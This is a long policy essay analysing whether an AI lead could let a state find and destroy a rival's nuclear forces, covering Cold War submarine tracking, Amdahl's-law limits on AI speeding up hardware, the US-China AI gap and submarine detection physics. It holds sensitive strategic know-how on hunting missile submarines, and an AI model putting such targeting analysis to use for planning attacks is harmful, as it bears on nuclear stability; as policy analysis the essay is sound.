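Outside experts have badly underestimated American intelligence before. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, write that in the early Cold War most RAND strategists assumed the United States couldn't find Soviet bomber bases in such a large and closed country. Two colleagues, Andrew Marshall and Joseph Loftus, knew that it could. American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people who returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and spy planes later photographed the bases. Marshall complained in 1960 that RAND had looked like "babes in the woods" in front of Air Force audiences who knew the facts.

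Experts then made a similar mistake about submarines. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. But the US Navy had a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, which could hear submarines hundreds of miles away. The network used a layer of the ocean where differences in temperature and pressure bend sound back toward the middle of the layer, so it travels far without fading much. The microphones couldn't find a submarine's exact position, but they showed American submarines and aircraft where to search.

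Geography also helped. Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so boats from the western Soviet Union had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. American submarines could meet them there and sometimes follow them for an entire patrol. They followed so closely that in 1970 alone they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* describes one of these missions. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* traveled 10,369 miles while following a Soviet missile submarine that traveled 8,871, apparently without being noticed. According to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*, the Navy guarded such operations so closely that even its top secret papers didn't mention them until the late 1970s. An outsider relying on published evidence in 1975 would have had good reasons to think Soviet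 submarines were safe, even though many of the submarines were not.

The advantage later weakened. In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines with longer-range missiles, which could threaten the United States from waters close to home. The Soviets also learned from spies inside the US Navy that the Americans were tracking their submarines, and made them quieter. Green and Long wrote that the United States took years to recover some of its ability to find them. Even so, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s was confident that he could strike the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

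None of this proves that an American first strike would have worked. Long and Green take no position on that, because the Soviet Union was also building harder silos and improving its ability to launch quickly. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to object to their frequent use of words such as "surely", "likely" and "could have". That objection is fair for mobile missiles, where much of the evidence is still secret. A declassified history of the National Security Agency includes two pages about its work against Soviet mobile missiles, but censors removed all the text on those pages.

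The same history does give the government's goal, which was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile missile force. That would have been impressive, but a program that only just met the goal would have left at least a quarter of the launchers intact.

Analysts should be careful about treating the lack of public evidence for a submarine-tracking method as evidence that it doesn't exist. But the weaknesses of early Soviet submarines are a poor guide to how vulnerable today's quieter American ones are.

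### Secrecy can also hide failure

Officials may be more willing to reveal old successes than old failures, so the public record could make secret programs look better than they were. Insiders can also be overconfident. The Submarine Force Museum quotes a senior American intelligence official who recalled that the Navy had expected to defeat the Soviet navy "easily, overwhelmingly". In the late 1970s, new sources showed that the American Navy would lose more submarines than it had thought, and it had to rewrite its war plan.

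Secrecy can make this kind of mistake harder to catch. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the US government divides its most sensitive weapons and intelligence work into "special access programs", each open to only a few people. Even players in a classified war game may learn nothing about how a secret capability works. One American war-gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that they exist and will work. Very few officials know about all these programs, and those who do are usually senior and very busy.

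A president considering a first strike would have better data than any outsider, but each of the president's advisers might have seen only part of the plan. The more the attack depended on secret systems working together, the fewer people could check whether it would work.

Publicly known failures can also mislead. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers without a confirmed kill. Skeptics often cite this as evidence that mobile missiles are nearly impossible to destroy. Long and Green object that the United States had not studied Iraqi launch sites carefully before the war, and that its slow aircraft had to locate each launcher precisely, whereas a nuclear missile could arrive quickly and would not have to land as close. These are good reasons not to predict from the Scud hunt, but they don't show how an attack on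 Chinese or Russian launchers would go.

### What qualitative analysis can and can't establish

Qualitative analysis is good at finding necessary conditions. Pimpale doesn't need classified data to show that an attacker who can't find a rival's submarines needs a missile defense that can stop the missiles they launch. Anyone can check this reasoning, and outsiders can use it to decide what evidence to look for.

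Physical limits also help outsiders estimate what a military can do. Missile flight times show how little warning a country could have, and the way sound travels through seawater limits what a sensor can detect, whatever AI its operators use. But these limits usually leave a wide range of possibilities. An outsider can use physics to rule out a perfect sensor, but not to work out whether a particular navy can detect a particular submarine from five miles away or from fifty.

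The direction of change is often clear as well. Missiles have become much more accurate since the 1980s, and satellites can photograph more of the world more often. It is harder to tell whether these improvements help attackers more than new ways of hiding help defenders. Stefanick (2025) argues that technologies for finding missile submarines can also protect them, and that protection will probably improve faster, so the submarines should remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Pimpale, by contrast, expects a country with better AI to produce new ways of finding weapons faster than its rival can respond. No public data can settle which side will improve faster.

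Arithmetic can turn some of these arguments into thresholds. An attacker who wants a 90 percent chance of destroying all of a rival's 100 dispersed launchers needs a 99.9 percent chance against each one, if the attacks are independent. To have the same chance of destroying three submarines, it needs a 96.5 percent chance against each. A government that claimed it could disarm its rival would have to believe that its odds were about this high, or that its defenses could stop the missiles from any launcher or submarine it missed.

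These calculations can't produce a trustworthy probability of success or precise dates, so Pimpale's estimate of two to five years is better read as an informed guess. They also can't show who would win a particular war, which depends on alert levels, hidden countermeasures and decisions that leaders haven't made yet.

Asking more experts doesn't solve the problem. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes workshops that RAND held in 2017 with AI researchers and nuclear specialists. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because it expected states to fool the AI with false data. AI has improved enormously since then, but the disagreement is partly about sensors, and the nuclear specialists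 still can't publish what they know about them.

Geist and Lohn add that a tracking system could be dangerous even if it didn't work, because a rival might believe that it did. The rival faces many of the same unknowns as an outside analyst. Its beliefs may matter more for predicting its behavior than the true chance of a successful strike.

### What governments could disclose or commission

Governments have a good reason to keep some of this information secret. If the United States revealed exactly how it tracked submarines, rivals would try to make theirs harder to find. Revealing a weakness in its own submarines would help an attacker. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it, or when they doubt that the rival could respond effectively. Tracking methods that a rival could easily defeat will usually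 stay secret.

A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about the technology. This may have strengthened deterrence, but it shows why outsiders should be careful with official claims. A government might exaggerate its abilities to frighten a rival, or understate them to avoid an arms race.

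Old records would be more useful and less risky to release. The United States could disclose more about how often it lost contact with Soviet submarines, how long it took to find them again, and whether it ever tracked all of them at once. The last question matters most for a first strike, because a high average detection rate can hide days when several submarines were untracked. Most of the Soviet boats are out of service, but some of the tracking methods may still be in use, so the government would probably have to remove technical details.

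For present forces, an independent panel with access to secret data could be more useful than public disclosure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) recommended a bipartisan commission to judge whether American nuclear forces could still deter China and Russia. Congress set up a commission on strategic posture that December, and it reported in 2023. A similar panel could run a model of a nuclear exchange with classified inputs, vary the assumptions about AI, and publish which inputs changed the result most, but not their values. It would need members who didn't work on the programs they were judging, and it should test for failures that several weapons could share as well as the performance of each weapon.

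Green and Long propose a single committee to oversee the secret programs that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies now manage separately. Its full-time staff would be able to see most of these programs. They mainly want better decisions about what to reveal, but the committee could also check whether a war plan relied on several secret systems that might all fail for the same reason.

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials and experts, and none was confident about predicting how AI would change international security. One retired general described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. The first uncertainty the paper lists is when and how AI will speed up research that matters to armed forces. AI companies could supply another part of the missing information by measuring how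 much their models shorten real projects in fields such as sensing or materials, including the time for physical experiments. Defense ministries could then compare those results with their own records of how long it takes to turn research into a working weapon.

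## Would an AI lead turn into fielded weapons in time?

An AI lead threatens a nuclear arsenal only once it has produced working satellites, drones and interceptors that are in service. For that to happen, AI has to make military hardware much cheaper and faster to build, and the lead has to last until the hardware is ready. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up software and AI research, but much less evidence that it speeds up building hardware.

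### Amdahl's law and the cost of a rocket

Amdahl's law, which limits how far AI can speed up research that depends on experiments, has a simple formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Even if s is infinite, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p). The formula works for costs as well as for time.

In Pimpale's figures for Rocket Lab and Firefly, 31 to 51 percent of spending is "cost of revenues", mostly the cost of building and launching rockets. Even if research and administration became free, total cost would therefore fall only two- to threefold. The table shows how much cheaper building and launching would have to become for total cost to fall tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts.

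| Research and administration become | Total cost falls by | For a tenfold fall, building and launching must become |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 2.0 to 3.2 times | 3.1 to 5.1 times cheaper |
| 20 times cheaper | 1.9 to 2.9 times | 4.7 to 6.8 times cheaper |
| 10 times cheaper | 1.8 to 2.6 times | 10 times cheaper |

The estimate in the first row is too generous, because some of the research budget pays for propellant, test facilities and hardware. Physical components also limit the savings in missile defense. Pimpale expects the cost of an American interceptor to fall from $70 million to $3 million, but its $21 million silo would hardly get cheaper, so the two together would still cost about a quarter as much as now.

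He replies that the cost of building a rocket also includes a lot of office work, since part of that cost pays for manufacturing and quality engineers, and part goes to suppliers with their own research and administration costs. Counting this work does increase the possible savings. If half of the cost of revenues goes on parts, and suppliers' costs divide up in the same way as the rocket companies', AI that made research and administration free all the way down the supply chain would make rockets about 3 to 5.5 times cheaper.

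Pimpale's example of the star tracker, whose price mostly covers design and testing, supports his case less than it seems to. Suppose the parts cost $5,000 and the maker sells 100 trackers at $100,000 each, so that design and testing cost $9.5 million. Spread over 10,000 trackers, that cost is $950 each, and the price could fall to about $6,000 without AI. Cutting the cost of design and testing by 90 percent would then save only another $855 per tracker. A first strike would require huge numbers of satellites and interceptors, so much of the saving would come from volume, and a rival with large factories could get it too.

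Pimpale also cites an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, in which aerospace manufacturing is in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. But exposure measures how closely an industry's work matches what AI can do, not how much money AI would save.

Large savings on building and launching are possible. By Pimpale's figures, putting a kilogram into low orbit costs about $12,900 on the Antares rocket and about $2,900 on SpaceX's Falcon 9. That is about a 4.5-fold difference, though he calls it sixfold. A tenfold fall would need savings in this range, and SpaceX achieved them without advanced AI, largely by landing and reusing its boosters, which took years of test flights.

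The leader's advantage in an arms race depends on how far its costs fall compared with its rival's. Pimpale's example, in which an interceptor becomes cheaper than the missile it stops, assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival whose AI was only months behind would soon get most of the same savings.

### From a design to a weapon in service

Amdahl's law also limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a ten-year weapons program has four years of design, three of testing and three of building up production. If AI made design ten times faster, halved the testing time and left production unchanged, the program would take 4.9 years. Even if design were instant, it would still take 4.5 years.

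AI should help most with design, particularly of software and electronics. Testing varies much more from one weapon to another. Pimpale notes that engineers can test an interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that hits the warhead, far more cheaply than the rocket that carries it, and can test solid-state lasers mostly on the ground. A system for finding submarines has to work in different seas, seasons and weather, so some of its testing has to wait for the seasons to change, even with AI's help.

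Past programs give some idea of how long the whole process takes.

| Program | Start | First use | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris submarine missile | 1956 | 1960 | One submarine on patrol with 16 missiles, and many more by 1967 |
| Sentinel missile defense, later Safeguard | 1967 | 1975 | One site, which Congress voted to defund the same year |
| GPS navigation satellites | 1973 | 1978 | A full constellation only in 1995 |
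| F-35 fighter | 2001 | 2015 | One squadron ready for combat |
| Starlink internet satellites | 2015 | 2019 | About 10,000 satellites in orbit by 2026 |
| The Pentagon's Space Development Agency | 2019 | 2023 | Fewer than 30 satellites by early 2024 |

Polaris shows that a government in a hurry can field a new kind of weapon in four years without AI, so Pimpale's estimate of two to five years for the whole build-up is not absurd. But Polaris began with one submarine, and a country that wants to disarm its rival needs nearly complete systems for several tasks at once.

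Starlink is the best precedent for building on this scale. Since the first launch in 2019, the number of Starlink satellites in orbit has grown by an average of about 1,400 a year. Pimpale's plan for missile defense includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, each weighing about a ton. Deploying them in three to five years would require launching 20,000 to 33,000 a year, or 14 to 23 times Starlink's average. If each rocket carried 100 tons, roughly what SpaceX intends for its Starship, the network would take about 1,000 launches, or nearly one a day to finish in three years.

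AI could design an interceptor well before anyone had the factories and launch pads to build and deploy it. Pimpale accepts this, and expects production lines and the pace of launches, rather than design, to determine how long missile defense takes.

Armed forces then have to learn to use what they receive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Another expert they interviewed attributed the difficulty to a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. Pimpale's scenario mostly avoids this problem by assuming that both countries already use AI throughout their armed forces and defense industries.

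The OpenAI paper's thought experiment, in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, describes the science, not the sensors a navy has deployed. Suppose a new kind of sensor normally takes ten years to research and ten more to build and deploy. If AI made only the research ten times faster, the total would fall from 20 years to 11, which is less than a twofold speedup. A sensor that arrived nine years early would still be a serious problem for a rival whose submarines have to last for decades.

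We don't know whether even the research would go ten times faster. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from incorrect theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues find the case for a speedup increasingly strong, but say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

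### AI research as a test case

The best measurements so far come from AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to the conclusions reprinted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that develops its own successors).

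The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the reason. It attributed most of the current speedup to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident in it.

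Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, a doubling is a large effect, and METR had unusually good access to the company's data.

The assessment also illustrates Amdahl's law. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the models improved only twice as fast. The staff may have exaggerated, since their answers came from informal polls and interviews. But the two numbers would also be consistent if AI made about 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest. Readers of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, make a similar point about coding. If half of a researcher's time goes to other work, and more coding can't replace that work, even instant coding can only double the amount of research.

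AI does much worse when it has to choose its own direction. The research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best agent achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

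AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure. Researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they left over half of their budget for AI use unspent.

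OpenAI's figures fall between these results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of this rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent.

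None of this defeats Pimpale's argument, since he expects people to keep doing whatever AI does badly. A country with skilled engineers would benefit from an AI that worked quickly but needed direction. The quality of the model also seems to matter a lot. In its own tests of research agents, the AI company Prime Intellect found big differences between models in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results, though no model invented a fundamentally new method. A country with better models might therefore get noticeably better research from the same number of engineers.

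The more serious problem is that AI research is unusually easy to speed up with AI, because its experiments run on computers and its product is software, which a company can copy at almost no cost. A twofold speedup there doesn't mean we should expect the same for a satellite or an underwater drone. For hardware engineering, Pimpale cites only early signs, such as a 3D modeling demonstration at Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and the company's efforts to train its models in electrical engineering. Neither shows that a team of engineers finished a working product sooner.

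### Software is ahead of schedule

Pimpale forecast that AI would manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. His starting point was one-hour software tasks, which AI could complete with 80 percent reliability when he wrote. But in September 2026 OpenAI announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That is at least three years earlier than Pimpale forecast.

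However, the new systems fall far short of the essay's standard of 80 percent reliability. They succeed on 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours, although OpenAI's researchers probably give their agents harder and messier work than a benchmark would. The benchmark Pimpale relied on is also reaching its limits. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated some of the runs.

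If software keeps advancing this quickly, the AI that Pimpale describes might exist well before 2032, but the weapons wouldn't arrive earlier by the same amount. The first American radar satellites are still due in 2028, and new factories and launch sites will take years to build however fast software improves. As design gets faster, those physical steps take up a larger share of the total time, so further progress in AI helps less.

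Early progress makes AI more likely to affect weapons programs that are already under way. It also gives rivals less time to protect their forces.

### How far ahead the United States is

Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026 and said it could easily reverse. Late in the year, the best Chinese models still trailed the best public American ones by some months. But this comparison leaves out unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released by the time of METR's assessment. Chinese companies may have some too. A gap of six months to a year seems a reasonable estimate.

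Whether such a gap grows depends mostly on whether both countries speed up. The table assumes that the United States starts seven months ahead and moves at twice the 2024–25 pace, the rate METR estimates for Anthropic. It gives the gap in months of progress at the 2024–25 pace.

| China's pace compared with 2024–25 | Gap after two years | Time China would need to reach the American level of that date |
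|---|---|---|
| The same | 31 months | 31 months |
| 1.5 times | 19 months | About 13 months |
| Twice | 7 months | 3.5 months |

A lead could therefore grow to more than two years fairly quickly, but only if AI did little for Chinese research. That seems unlikely, since Chinese developers have good models of their own and can use AI in the same way.

The gap would grow much more if AI research became self-sustaining, with each improvement leading to another at least as large. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger for that to happen. In a simple model, feedback at a fifth of the necessary strength turns each gain into 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 times the original, so the leader gains an extra 25% but the growth doesn't sustain itself. However, Naam warns that forecasters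 have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he wrote before METR published its assessment, which makes strong feedback look more plausible than it did in September.

A lead in computing power could also widen the gap. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States, because it has fewer chips. With a tenth of the computing power, a country could run only about a tenth as many copies of a given model on weapons research. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether a tenfold advantage in computing would make scientific discovery decisively faster. It might not if most of the research time were spent waiting for physical experiments.

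The American advantage in chips may not last either. It depends on export controls, which keep China from buying the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Pimpale expects both countries to have complete chip industries of their own by about 2030, two years before his scenario begins. He thinks slower AI progress would favor China, which has more industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centers.

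Several things keep the gap small. Ideas spread quickly between companies. OpenAI's o1 was the first major model to reason at length before answering, and competitors including China's DeepSeek soon copied the approach. Companies can also train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. Stealing a model outright is harder, because its files can run to several terabytes, but it would save the thief the whole cost of training. Open models, which anyone can download, also help everyone who is behind.

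American companies and the US government have started to restrict access to some technical details and models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a US export-control directive kept Claude Fable 5 from the public in June 2026. Rivals can't distill a model without access to it. But AI companies make money by selling access, so keeping the best models secret for years would be expensive unless the government paid for it.

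### A lead of months and a build-up of years

The build-up would take at least three years unless the leader had started early, and might take five. If the lead stayed between seven months and a year, the rival would have equally good AI for the last two to four and a half years of the build-up, and could use it to design countermeasures while the leader was still building factories. A lead that had grown to 31 months before the build-up began would be far more dangerous. The rival would then have equally good AI for only the last five months of a three-year build-up, though it would still have it for the last 29 months of a five-year one.

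The rival can respond before it has better AI, and it doesn't have to respond in every area. It could cover the roads its mobile launchers use within weeks or months, while a new class of submarine would take at least five years. So a short lead is much more useful against forces that are slow to change. A short lead would be enough to disarm the rival only if none of the quick countermeasures worked.

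On current evidence, an American lead of less than a year is too short to field the weapons in time. The lead would have to grow severalfold, or the build-up would have to start long before the rival noticed. The lead could grow that much if METR's findings hold and China falls behind in using AI for research. But it would be hard to hide a build-up that required thousands of rocket launches, or even hundreds.

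### What to measure

Company accounts are a good place to look for the cost savings. Pimpale cites filings that put Rocket Lab's cost per launch at $5.7 million in 2024. If he is right about a tenfold saving, the cost of a similar launch should be heading toward $600,000 by the mid-2030s. Research and administration should get cheaper first, but a tenfold saving also requires the cost of building and launching each rocket to fall by at least a factor of three.

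To measure how much AI speeds up hardware development, researchers could give similar teams of engineers the same project, with and without the best AI, and time them until a prototype passes its tests. They should also time the step from that prototype to the thousandth reliable copy, since Pimpale considers this the most uncertain part. Researchers could infer very little about when a weapon could enter service from the design stage alone.

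Measuring the lead would require an independent evaluator to test the best American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, on the same private tasks. METR's assessment covers one American company, and a similar study of a leading Chinese developer would show whether AI is speeding up research there as much. Pruet and colleagues also suggest tracking how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce and how long it would take to redirect its computing power to national purposes in an emergency. That delay could matter a great deal for the United States, where private companies own most of the chips.

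## Could submarines, mobile launchers and silos be found and destroyed?

Cheaper satellites and drones help an attacker only if they can find the weapons a rival has hidden. On present evidence, American submarines in the open ocean are the hardest part of any nuclear force to neutralize. China's submarines are easier to find, so China depends more on its mobile launchers.

### Listening for submarines

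Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies mostly look for submarines by listening. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. Because passive sonar makes no sound, the listener can stay hidden, but it usually gives the direction of the noise and not the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo. It works even against a silent submarine, but the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect them, and can steer clear.

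Passive sonar has become less useful as submarines have become quieter. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) notes that nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. He also reports estimates by Chinese naval researchers of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific.

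| American sonar | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the figures for slow submarines matter most. A line of seabed arrays across the strait would need two arrays at the longest of those ranges and 25 at the shortest.

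The ranges vary so much because ocean conditions vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can change a hundredfold between winter and summer. East of Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Climate change may make submarines even harder to hear. Warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers, and NATO scientists' models suggest that this could sharply reduce sonar range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

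AI could help find submarines by separating their faint noise from other sounds. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) finds that this is the only new technology in the debate that can really improve detection, but expects gradual gains. Stefanick reports that neural networks still do worse when the signal is weak relative to the noise, and that the best results come from combining them with older methods and knowledge of ocean physics.

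Sound weakens with distance, which limits how far better software can extend the range at which a submarine is detected. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, doubling the range means detecting a signal a quarter as strong. The exact figure depends on the water, but a large increase in range would always require detecting much fainter sounds.

### Radar, lasers and magnetic sensors

Pimpale also considers finding submarines with radar and lasers in space. Specialists are mostly doubtful about both.

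Radar can't penetrate seawater, so it would have to detect the disturbance that a submarine makes at the surface. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) write in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimeters. A radar satellite might detect these in its most detailed mode, but that mode covers such a small area that its operators would already have to know where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 kilometers an hour) at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable surface waves.

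A submarine also leaves a wake of churned water, which can slowly spread to the surface and change its temperature or texture. Both superpowers studied these wakes intensively from the 1970s. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can use them to find submarines that stay deep and slow. The Chinese research he cites supports this, finding that the chance of detection falls sharply with greater depth, lower speed and stronger wind.

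A laser can reach some way below the surface, but clouds and sea ice block it. Clouds cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, and sea ice covers some of Russia's Arctic patrol areas. Even in clear weather, very little light returns from deep water. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts to hit a submarine with three pulses as it passed overhead, and any other object about 10 meters across would look the same.

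Covering enough ocean is another problem. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 kilometers a second. If its laser beam scanned a strip 10 meters wide, the satellite would take about four and a half years to cover 10 million square kilometers of ocean once, even if it never passed over anything else. More beams and satellites would shorten this, but each beam needs its own powerful laser.

Magnetic sensors detect the distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Diving deeper or slowing down doesn't reduce the distortion itself, but the signal fades with the cube of distance, so it is an eighth as strong at twice the distance. Stefanick puts the detection range at about a kilometer. Some people claim that new quantum sensors could detect a submarine at 6 kilometers, where the signal is 1/216 as strong as at one kilometer. A sensor that sensitive would be easier to fool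 with a decoy. Asia Times reports that magnetic detection is better for confirming a submarine's position at short range than for finding it in the first place.

CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* warns that methods like these could reveal the location of missile submarines. They might well reveal one occasionally, but a first strike would require knowing where every submarine is at the same time.

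### One detection and a whole fleet

A submarine's position goes out of date quickly. If an attacker loses track of a submarine moving at 5 knots, a day later the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometers. A hunter that could detect everything within 10 kilometers while traveling at 10 kilometers an hour would need about 32 days to search that circle once.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose satellites divide 10 million square kilometers of ocean into squares of one square kilometer, and wrongly report a submarine in one square out of every million. Each complete scan would produce about ten false submarines, roughly as many as the real American ones at sea. If the satellites scanned every hour, software would have to distinguish real submarines from about 240 false reports a day. More sensitive sensors would detect fainter submarines but also produce more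 false reports. Stefanick explains that above some density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power.

His example deliberately favors the attacker. Five Chinese or Russian missile submarines patrol separate areas of 600,000 square kilometers each. The United States knows the boundaries and sends two attack submarines into each area to hunt the missile submarine there. The attack submarines detect anything within 10 kilometers, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance.

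Two attack submarines could cover one area in about 63 days. If the missile submarine kept still, they would certainly find it. But a moving submarine can slip into water that they have already searched, so the chance of finding it within t days is about

1 − e^(−t/63)

This gives about a 95 percent chance of finding each one within 180 days. The chance of finding all five in that time is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. The chance of finding all five within 60 days is only about 10 percent.

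If AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometers, the 180 days would fall to 90. To get the same result within a week, the hunters would need a range of around 260 kilometers. If sound spread evenly in all directions, they would have to recognize sounds about 660 times fainter, which seems beyond what software alone could do.

Stefanick concludes that an attacker would do better to follow each submarine from the moment it leaves port, as the US Navy often did in the Cold War. This avoids the search, but the pursuer has to stay in contact for weeks without being heard. Passive sonar gives only the target's direction, so the pursuer must keep maneuvering to work out the distance, and to do that it needs to be quieter and faster than the target. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage over China or Russia that it had over the Soviet Union.

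### Home waters and the open ocean

Russia, like China, keeps most of its missile submarines in defended waters near home, called bastions, partly because the submarines would have to pass close to American allies to reach the open ocean. Aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors can protect these waters. Each country's patrol areas cover about 3 million square kilometers. An attacker would have much less water to search than in the open Atlantic or Pacific, but would be exposed to these defenses while searching.

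The longer an attack submarine searches for missile submarines, the more likely the defender is to find it. If the defender's sensors find intruders at a rate a, and the intruder finds missile submarines at a rate b, the chance that the defender succeeds first is a/(a + b). If a is three times b, that chance is 75 percent. The defender can raise it by adding cheap sensors to the seabed. A missile submarine can also lead a pursuer past the sensors, which CIA analysts called "delousing".

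In 2017 Chinese state media described a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Russia is developing the Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometers. Stefanick can't confirm that it works as advertised, but even a simple decoy could play a recording of a real submarine.

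The attacker would also be short of submarines. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Sending ten into each country's bastions would use 40 percent of the 2022 fleet, when the navy would also want submarines to defend Taiwan and protect its aircraft carriers.

The bastions are much less of an obstacle in peacetime, when China often has only one missile submarine at sea, or none, because following one submarine is much easier than finding five. China's submarines therefore add little protection against a surprise attack today, though they could add much more after weeks of tension. They may also become harder to follow. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described China's undersea build-up as perhaps the most consequential since the Cold War.

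American submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometers of the Atlantic and Pacific, and they don't need other ships to protect them. Stefanick says that searching this area would take about ten times as long as searching the bastions, or about five years instead of 180 days in his example. The real search would be harder, because a 10-kilometer detection range is probably far too long for what he considers the quietest nuclear submarines in the world. A Chinese force would also be working far from its bases. Its best opportunity would be just outside American ports, where the US Navy already escorts its missile submarines until they can dive.

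### Could drones follow them instead?

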